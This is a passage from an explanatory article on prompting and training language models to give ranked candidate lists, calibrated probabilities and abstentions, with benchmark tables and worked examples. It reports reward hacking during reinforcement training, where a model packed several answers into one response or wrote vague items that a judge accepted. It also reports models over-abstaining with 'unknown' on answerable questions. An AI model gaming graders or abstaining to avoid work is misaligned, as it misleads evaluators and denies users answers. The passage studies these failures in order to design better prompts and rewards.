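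The researchers then compared prompting with two kinds of training, all on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, in this case correct responses from a stronger model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it produces its own responses, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They used three rewards for lists:

- **Accuracy** gives full reward if the correct answer is anywhere in the list.
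- **Rank** gives 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on.
- **Judged rank** does the same, but another language model decides whether an item means the same as the correct answer, so different wording can count.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in each format, the mean reciprocal rank (also out of 100), and the average list length.

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | List | Reciprocal rank | Items per list |
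|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 13 | 43 | 40 | 33 | 2.4 |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 40 | 48 | 58 | 40 | 142 |
| Supervised, short answer | 38 | 47 | 51 | 39 | 14 |
| Supervised, list | 11 | 1 | 49 | 42 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39 | 46 | 40 | 33 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement, short answer | 37 | 25 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement, list (accuracy) | 22 | 19 | 57 | 40 | 5.9 |
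| Reinforcement, list (rank) | 18 | 22 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Reinforcement, list (judged rank) | 20 | 30 | 61 | 49 | 4.5 |

Training the model to imitate lists made it write them even when the prompt asked for a short answer, so it scored 1% in that format. Reinforcement with list rewards worked better on lists and lowered scores in other formats less, although the short-answer score still fell well below the original 43%. The judged rank reward gave the best ordering with lists of a manageable length. The plain rank reward produced longer lists because it did not penalize extra items below the correct answer.

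The training also shows how a model can exploit a loosely defined list. The reward for short answers checked only whether the correct text appeared in the response, and the model learned to pack several answers into one. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the model learned to write vague or grouped items that the judge accepted, and its reciprocal rank fell from 49 to 26. The phrase "One per line" in line 3 rules out an item like "Lisbon, Porto or another Portuguese port".

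List accuracy is hard to interpret without list length. After training with the accuracy reward, the small Qwen3 4B reached 72%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68%. But it was one of four models whose lists grew to an average of more than 700 items under the accuracy and rank rewards.

The benchmark also marked some lists wrong only because it accepted a single answer. The researchers re-scored 1,149 lists against sets of answers that experts considered valid. They found a valid answer in 43 lists that had counted as wrong, in addition to the 233 that had counted as right.

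#### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors make a ranked list of this kind, called a differential diagnosis, early in a case to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 written cases in stages, from the differential diagnosis through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. According to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD, every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, while failure rates for the final diagnosis were below 40%.

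The scoring explains much of the first figure. A response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose the answer key for the city puzzle were Lisbon, Porto and Valparaíso. A list of those three plus Genoa would fail, and so would a list of only Genoa. With partial credit, accuracy was about 75% on differential diagnosis and 85–95% on final diagnosis and treatment, according to the commentary. The two measures are compatible because a model with an independent 75% chance of handling each of six options correctly would get all six right only 18% of the time, a failure rate of 82%.

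A list with one item too many counts as a failure, just like a list with only one item, so the failure rate can't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle on a single answer too early. Differential diagnosis still had the lowest accuracy with partial credit, but the weakness is much smaller than "80% failure" suggests. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors on the same cases.

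A prompt should make clear whether it is worse to omit a candidate or to list an extra one. The 0.05 cut-off in line 3 does this for the city puzzle, since it keeps Valparaíso and excludes cities at 1%. A lower cut-off would make sense for a dangerous illness.

### A probability for each candidate and for "something else"

Line 4 lets the user see how far apart the candidates are. Taveekitworachai and colleagues name the lack of this information as a limitation of their own lists, in which a first item at 50% looks the same as one that barely leads. The entry for "something else" keeps the model from dividing all the probability among the cities it listed. Requiring a total of 1 keeps it from rating each city separately and giving Lisbon 0.80 and Porto 0.70. These instructions don't ensure that the probabilities match how often the answers are right, which has to be measured separately.

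### The exact "unknown" output

Line 5 prevents replies such as "It could well be Lisbon, though I can't be certain", which neither commit nor abstain. A fixed word also lets software tell an abstention from a malfunction. Min and colleagues counted unreadable output as wrong rather than as "unknown", because a model that often broke the format would otherwise look cautious.

Allowing models to abstain doesn't ensure that they will. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of them. The prompt let models leave the choice empty and give a code for the reason. A safety version also required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model still chose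 an option when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA, basic prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, basic prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

On questions that still had a correct option, the safety prompt lowered the accuracy of four of the models by about 1 percentage point on average. Grok 3's accuracy fell more, so part of its large improvement came from a general reluctance to answer. For the other four, the prompt prevented about 18 wrong choices per 100 questions without a correct option. At *L* = 1, this outweighs the loss of 1 correct answer per 100 answerable questions if more than about one question in 19 lacks a correct option. In an ordinary exam, where every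 question has a correct option, the prompt would slightly lower the score.

A prompt with a closed set of options should have separate outputs for "none of these" and "unknown", or a reason code like the one Handler and colleagues used, because a doctor who knows the right treatment but can't find it among the options is not uncertain.

They also tested open-ended health questions. In 21% to 45% of cases across 861 of these questions, models answered when they should have asked for details, expressed doubt or urged the patient to seek care. The safety prompt lowered this rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. The errors were concentrated in questions that lacked important details but contained no sign of danger, where the rate with the basic prompt was 73% to 96%, compared with 5% to 36% when the symptoms suggested an emergency. The safety prompt did not make models more evasive on questions with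 enough detail. On another 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers, every model still failed more than half the time with the safety prompt. Language models graded all these answers. The main grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested, but a second grader mostly agreed with it.

### How "unknown" becomes an escape

The opposite problem, excessive abstention, arises when a prompt allows "unknown" without defining when to use it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 14,267 answerable questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. One prompt told the model to respond "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and then to give its best guess anyway. Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions, although it answered about 32% correctly when the prompt simply asked for an answer. GPT-5 mini abstained on 71%, and about 36% of the guesses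 it gave after abstaining were correct.

A general instruction to be cautious can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues told their models to answer "unknown" if they were uncertain whether the record was complete. Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of question fell slightly. The instruction helped Gemma, which had answered "unknown" too rarely without it. Gemma's unjustified "no" answers fell from 45% to 31%, while its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose only from 5% to 7%.

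Suppose the city puzzle includes the fourth clue, the francesinha, but line 5 reads only "Write UNKNOWN if you are not sure". A model can identify the city by connecting the sandwich with Porto, but it can also skip that step and write UNKNOWN. That output would be identical to a justified abstention on the original three clues. Adding "difficult questions" to the permitted reasons for abstaining would make this worse, because a difficult question can still include enough evidence to answer it.

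The prompt above closes most of this gap by making UNKNOWN depend on the probabilities and requiring the list in either case, so abstaining saves the model no work. A model could still avoid committing by giving every candidate a low probability, but someone who knows the answers can detect this. If candidates given a probability of 0.40 are right 80% of the time, the model is understating its probabilities.

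### The stated penalty

Line 6 prevents the model from assuming ordinary exam scoring, in which a guess costs nothing. The full I-CALM prompt has three parts. It asks for the model's confidence in its answer, and it announces payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also sets out five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA show what each part does:

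| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 26% |
| I-CALM without principles | 68% | 42% |

The payoffs and the principles both make the model answer less often and reduce its errors. Asking for confidence does the opposite, and removing that request lowers coverage from 56% to 25%. Stating a number seems to prevent blanket abstention, which is another reason to keep line 4. With the full prompt, the model also chose better which answers to withhold, as about 20% of the withheld guesses were right, compared with 36% under plain permission. However, when the principles were added, the share of correct answers that were withheld rose from 10% to 19%.

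Whether 29% coverage is practical depends on the error penalty *L*, though Zong and colleagues consider it too low. At *L* = 1, plain permission and the full prompt both score about 16 points per 100 questions. At *L* = 3, plain permission scores about 3 points, while the full prompt loses about 24.

Including payoffs in the prompt affected the model much more than changing their size. In the full prompt, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 should have raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowered coverage, but coverage stayed at about 60%. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. The model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but coverage stayed at 69% and selective risk was still above 40%. Offering 40 points for "I don't know", when a correct answer earned only 1, lowered coverage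 only to about 43%, although the model should have answered none of the questions.

Leaving the calculation to the model is therefore risky. Line 5 states the threshold of 0.50 directly, and software can check the verdict against the list. Zong and colleagues tested a similar approach, sorting answers by stated confidence and keeping enough of the most confident ones to match I-CALM's coverage. Selective risk under this approach was lower than I-CALM's for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), almost equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and higher for Llama 3 8B (57% against 52%). Neither method can supply missing knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 100% to 74%, but selective risk stayed at 87%.

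### What evidence would change the verdict

Line 7 has the model name a missing fact, so an "unknown" verdict still gives the user something to look for. The named fact also helps check for the escape described above. If the prompt already contains that fact, or if it would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, the model probably didn't abstain for lack of evidence.

Asking a model to describe its evidence doesn't reliably improve its judgement. Min and colleagues tested a prompt that required the model to write down what the question and the evidence each covered before deciding whether the record was complete. Compared with a prompt that only explained the rule, this raised accuracy from 80% to 83% for Qwen and from 84% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it from 75% to 71% for Gemma. When the models went wrong, they had most often misdescribed what the evidence covered, though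 their descriptions let a reader see where the mistake began.

In the city puzzle, a good reply to line 7 would be "whether the city is a national capital". If it is, Porto and Valparaíso are ruled out and Lisbon's probability rises to at least 0.69, which is enough to commit to an answer. If it isn't, Lisbon is ruled out and Porto rises to at least 0.45, which may still fall short of the threshold. The user can look up that fact and ask again. A model that receives its evidence in stages also has to decide when to stop requesting more.

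## Getting probabilities for the candidates and calibrating them

The prompt above asks the model to state its probabilities. Two other methods are common. The first is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and read off its probability for "yes". The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back.

| Method | Procedure for the city puzzle | Cost | Access needed |
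|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask for a list of cities with a probability for each | One call | Text output |
| Probability of "true" | For each city, ask "Is this the correct answer?" and read off the probability of "yes" | One short call per city | Token probabilities, or an interface that returns a probability |
| Repeated sampling | Ask for one city 20 times, group equivalent names and count them | 20 calls, plus the grouping | Text output, with random variation switched on |

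### Asking in words

In an early test, Lin, Hilton and Evans (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022) gave GPT-3 arithmetic questions with up to 50 worked examples in the prompt. The model's stated probabilities were visibly wrong at first, began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 were almost as good as those of versions trained on more than 2,500.

Later chatbots needed less help to give calibrated probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied models that developers had trained on human feedback. The models' internal probabilities were consistently too high, but the probabilities they stated in words were better calibrated. Asking for several guesses at once improved calibration further, which is another reason to ask for a ranked list even when the user wants only one answer. Tian and colleagues compare this improvement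 to the psychological finding that people judge better after considering the opposite view.

Confidence scores typically fail by bunching near the top of the scale. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of multiple-choice questions. When nearly all the scores are the same, they can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

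### The probability that an answer is true

Suppose a prompt gives the clues and ends with "Is Lisbon the correct answer? A) Yes B) No". The probability the model assigns to "A" as its next token (a word or piece of a word) can serve as the probability that Lisbon is correct.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tried this on 817 questions about common misconceptions. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect sorting. With Google's PaLM 2, scoring answers by the probability of generating the whole answer gave an AUROC of 0.40, while the yes/no question gave 0.74. With GPT-3, the yes/no question was no better than chance, at 0.48.

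They also listed several sampled answers as lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. The probabilities changed with the order of the options, correct answers with different wording split the probability, and the model had to pick something even if every option was wrong. Shuffling the options and averaging the results reduced the effect of order. To address the forced choice, they added "none of the above" and used its probability as a warning sign, which raised PaLM 2's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73.

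Asking a separate yes/no question about each candidate keeps the candidates from competing for probability, but the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. This method also fails when the model has learned a falsehood, because it will then give its own wrong answer a high probability of being correct.

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so Ren and colleagues could not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer interfaces return a probability directly. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes one for questions with a limited set of answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), it can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose from a list or give a score. It accepts up to 400 questions per request, so a developer could check every city on a long list in one call. *llm-openai-decisions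 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens.

### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model answers "Lisbon" in 9 of 20 samples, Lisbon's share is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.11. Rare candidates are easy to miss, since a city that the model names 5% of the time will be missing from 36% of sets of 20 samples.

Researchers also have to group equivalent answers, such as "Lisbon", "Lisboa" and "It's Lisbon". They often do this with a model that tests whether two answers imply each other. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes the resulting groups as quite noisy. Its method instead has a language model list the distinct answers in one call, then matches each sampled answer to the closest one on the list.

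Sampling fails most seriously when a model repeats the same error. If it answers "Lisbon" 20 times out of 20 and the city is Porto, the wrong answer gets a share of 1.0. More samples can't reveal the mistake, because they only measure how often the model gives an answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, and that four common detection methods all perform poorly on them. Adding information from a second model improved detection.

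A second model is not fully independent of the first, though. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the same document questions to models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same ones.

### Three scores for ten forecasts

Suppose a model names a city in each of ten puzzles. It gives five of its answers a probability of 0.90, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.30, and two are right.

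Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. In each group, it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share that were right, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in group *b*, *p̄*<sub>b</sub> is that group's average probability, and *ȳ*<sub>b</sub> is the share of its forecasts that were right. Both groups in the example have a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

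The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log score is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln q_i$$

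| Stated probability | Right | Wrong | Sum of squared errors | Sum of log penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 | 4 × 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.72 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 | 2 × 1.204 + 3 × 0.357 = 3.48 |
| Average over all ten | | | 0.210 | 0.620 |

Now compare the model with a forecaster who gives every answer 0.60, the overall share that were right:

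| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.620 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |

ECE gives a better score to the forecaster whose probabilities are useless for choosing which answers to withhold. It also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. With all ten of the model's forecasts in a single group, the average probability and the share of correct answers are both 0.60, so the ECE falls to zero.

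Here, the difficulty of the questions contributes 0.24 to the Brier score, the model's ability to sort right answers from wrong ones subtracts 0.04, and miscalibration adds 0.01, for a total of 0.21. Perfect calibration would therefore improve the score only to 0.20. Because difficulty has such a large effect, Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

The log score can depend heavily on a single mistake. If the model had given its one wrong 0.90 answer a probability of 0.999, its log score would have risen from 0.62 to 1.08, but its Brier score only from 0.210 to 0.229. A wrong answer with a probability of exactly 1 makes the log score infinite. An infinite penalty may be appropriate when confident errors are disastrous, but rounding can also cause one. In Willison's example, OpenAI's interface returned a probability of exactly 0.0 that a photo of two pelicans contained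 a mammal.

The Brier and log scores are both "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Neither shows how much of the loss was avoidable. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented worlds in which the exact probabilities are known. One of its memos describes a paper under review whose chance of acceptance is exactly 0.86, because the researchers wrote the rule for acceptance and hid some of the facts it uses. They could then find the avoidable loss by subtracting the log score of the true probabilities from the model's log score.

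### How well calibrated current models are

The answer varies greatly with the task. In Sánchez's test, models searched financial documents and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one version, they had only the relevant files, and in another, they had to find those files among many others. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted whether it would solve open problems in geometric analysis. The first four rows of the table cover only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90.

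| Task | Model | Average confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant files only | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Relevant files only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| All files | Claude Fable 5 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| All files | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Open mathematics problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or higher for all 123 answers. The test had just 41 questions, which each model answered three times. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, which made overconfidence look worse than it was.

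The mathematics result is partly due to selection. The model compiled the list of problems, keeping only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and a list chosen this way tends to include problems whose chances were overestimated. It solved 9 of the 87 problems that remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 0.50 for every problem would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 0.10 about 0.09.

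Its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 0.75 (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.71, though nine successes are too few to estimate it precisely. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the estimates can help people choose which problems to try first, but not judge how likely success is.

Models do better on conventional questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated probability of 0.25 would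 score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so recent models are not necessarily well calibrated.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that involved filling gaps in proofs. The models differed more at the highest confidence level, which matters for anyone who acts only on confident answers. At that level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

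Calibration has improved over the long term. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Calibration error on the exam fell from 89% for GPT-4o to 50% for GPT-5. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The organisers had discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which made those older models look especially overconfident.

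Examples in the prompt don't reliably improve calibration. Dai and colleagues increased the number of labelled memos in the prompt from 0 to 50. In the peer-review world, this reduced the avoidable part of the log score from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to return decisions and probabilities, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Calibrating a whole list

A ranked list can be wrong in ways that a check of the first candidate misses. Suppose a model lists three cities and "something else" for each of 100 puzzles with known answers:

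| Entry | Average probability | Times it was correct | Probability so far | Correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 0.55 | 45 | 0.55 | 45 |
| Second city | 0.22 | 21 | 0.77 | 66 |
| Third city | 0.13 | 10 | 0.90 | 76 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 24 | 1.00 | 100 |

Over the 100 puzzles, the first city was right 45 times, while the model's probabilities implied 55. The top two cities contained the answer 66 times instead of the implied 77, and the top three contained it 76 times instead of 90. "Something else" was correct 24 times instead of 10. Bad luck could just about explain the first city's shortfall, but the count for "something else" is far outside the normal range.

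Most of the overconfidence comes from cities missing from the model's list. Raising "something else" to 0.24 and shrinking the other entries in proportion gives 0.46, 0.19 and 0.11, close to the observed 45, 21 and 10. The model compared the cities on its list well but overestimated how often the list was complete. Someone who checked only the first candidate would have wrongly concluded that the model favoured it too strongly over the second.

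Errors can cancel out in these averages, so it's worth splitting the first candidates by probability. Suppose the model gave its first city a probability of 0.75 in 50 of the puzzles and was right in 30 of them (60%), and gave it 0.35 in the other 50 and was right in 15 (30%). It was overconfident in both groups, by 15 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

### Recalibrating with a logistic fit

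A logistic fit turns each stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *q*:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Software chooses the values of *a* and *b* that give the best log score on questions with known answers. A value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and a negative *a* lowers all of them. For the two groups above, the fit gives *a* = −0.40 and *b* = 0.73, which turns 0.75 into 0.60 and 0.35 into 0.30. The same formula also adjusts probabilities that did not appear in those groups, so 0.90 becomes 0.77.

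An operator can apply the correction to the threshold instead. At an error penalty of *L* = 1, the model should commit when the corrected probability is above 0.50, which corresponds to a stated probability of 0.63. At *L* = 3, the threshold is 0.75, which corresponds to a stated probability of 0.89.

The test has to use new questions, because the curve was fitted to the old ones and in this example would give an ECE of exactly zero on them. Suppose that in another 100 puzzles, the model is right in 31 of the 50 where it gives a probability of 0.75, and in 14 of the 50 where it gives 0.35. The correction reduces the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.219. The AUROC stays the same, since the correction doesn't change the order of the answers.

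The simplest way to calibrate a whole list is to fit a curve for "something else", rescale the named candidates' probabilities to fill the remainder, and then recheck the first candidates.

People with access to token probabilities often use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted this constant on 1,000 questions kept separate from the main test. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which is large enough to turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.75 when there are two options. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046.

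No such correction can distinguish between answers that originally had the same probability. Changing every 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% would make the model calibrated on Sánchez's questions, but a system using those numbers would release every answer at *L* = 3 and none at *L* = 9.

### Lists and thresholds with an error guarantee

Conformal methods use past questions to choose how long a list should be, or which answers to release, so that errors stay below a chosen limit. They don't need calibrated probabilities. Poor scores only lengthen the lists or reduce the number of answers released.

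A list length is sufficient if lists of that length contain the correct answer to at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α) of *n* held-out questions, rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate. In the 100 puzzles above, a 75% guarantee needs 101 × 0.75 = 75.75, or 76 puzzles. Lists of three cities contained the answer 76 times, so three cities are enough, even though their stated probabilities added up to 90%. An 80% guarantee needs 81 puzzles, which lists of three don't reach, so the model must name more cities or include "something else", which amounts to answering "unknown". A common refinement lets the length vary, adding cities until their total probability passes a cut-off, so easy puzzles get shorter lists.

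The formal guarantee is

$$P(\text{the list contains the correct answer}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

This probability is an average over possible sets of held-out questions and possible new questions, so a particular list's chance of containing the answer may not be 75%. Lists could contain the answer for 95% of easy puzzles and 55% of hard ones and still meet the guarantee.

When the user needs a single answer, the same approach can set a release threshold. In Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, the system releases an answer if its uncertainty score is no higher than a cut-off *u*. The guarantee is

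$$P\big(R(u)\leq\alpha\big)\geq 1-\delta$$

where *R*(*u*) is the selective risk at that cut-off and δ is the chance that an unlucky set of held-out questions leads to a bad cut-off.

COIN computes an upper limit on the true error rate, because the error rate on the held-out questions might be low by luck. This limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still at least δ. Suppose 100 held-out answers pass a cut-off and 4 are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 8.9%, so the cut-off meets a target of 10% but not one of 5%. Even with no errors, it takes 29 answers to establish a rate below 10%. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best would make lucky results more likely, so COIN accepts a cut-off only if all stricter ones also meet the target.

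Both guarantees assume that the held-out and new questions are independent draws from the same source. Suppose 80 of the 100 released answers were about capital cities, with one error, and 20 were about small towns, with three errors, for an overall error rate of 4%. If users then start asking only about small towns, about 15% of the released answers will be wrong, although the cut-off met its 10% target. A new version of the model or a different prompt can also push the error rate above the target. The operator has to collect new held-out questions when the mix changes, or set a separate cut-off for each type of question.

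Jiang and colleagues use conformal methods to give a vaguer answer instead of a list or "unknown". Their system samples answers, groups them, and forms larger and larger sets around the most common one. A language model then writes a statement that covers each set, and the system uses held-out questions to set how vague the final statement must be. In the city puzzle, the answer might be "a port in Portugal", which covers both Lisbon and Porto. The system adds similar answers before more probable ones, because a set such as Lisbon and Valparaíso is hard to describe naturally. With this method, a small model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. A vague answer is easier to get right, so the result is only useful if "a port in Portugal" is enough for the user.

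### Whether confidence controls abstention

A model can have useful probabilities but not use them to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied this in four phases, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all older than the leading models of late 2026.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded their corrected token probabilities. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, the models could abstain, and the researchers urged caution in the prompt, warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other factors tested. It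 was about equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%.

Confidence still explained less than half of the variation in abstaining, and the abstentions were not very selective. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose only to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, it gave 33.7 fewer correct answers and 22.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if *L* is above about 1.5.

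The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3. The researchers compared the network's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from shifting probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

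This is good evidence that the internal signal controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents belief in the answer. The researchers defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The 67% figure also includes changes in the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome the figure is supposed to explain.

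In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold between 0% and 100%. Models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they did not apply the thresholds accurately. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase. The results therefore show only that some models, with suitable prompts, can use their confidence to decide when to abstain.

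Stated confidence may reflect a model's readiness to answer more than its chance of being right. In Kumaran's follow-up study, models first answered and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. They then saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for corrected token probabilities. Numerical ratings predicted the later decision to give the answer much better than they predicted correctness, typically by 0.20 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02.

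Models may abstain when their stated confidence is low, so stated confidence could predict abstention well even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. Token probabilities are therefore the better starting point for calibration where they are available.

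Other evidence suggests that models hardly adjust to the penalty for an error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. Models kept answering nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. This agrees with the I-CALM tests, in which the size of the payoffs barely affected coverage. The results may differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues' fourth phase because the prompts there gave the model a threshold instead of leaving it to work one out from a penalty.

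Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold outside the model, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the commitment threshold for the given penalty. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "unknown" every time. Their stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, so too many wrong answers passed the threshold. An operator who applies the threshold in software therefore has to correct the probabilities first.

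## Deciding when to commit as evidence arrives in stages

So far, all the clues in the city puzzle have come at once. Suppose the traveller now remembers that a tour guide talked about an earthquake. An earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, so guides there might mention one on 60% of tours. We'll assume the figure is 30% in Valparaíso and 10% in Porto and everywhere else.

Bayes' rule turns these figures into new probabilities. It multiplies each city's old probability by the chance of the new clue if that city is correct, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

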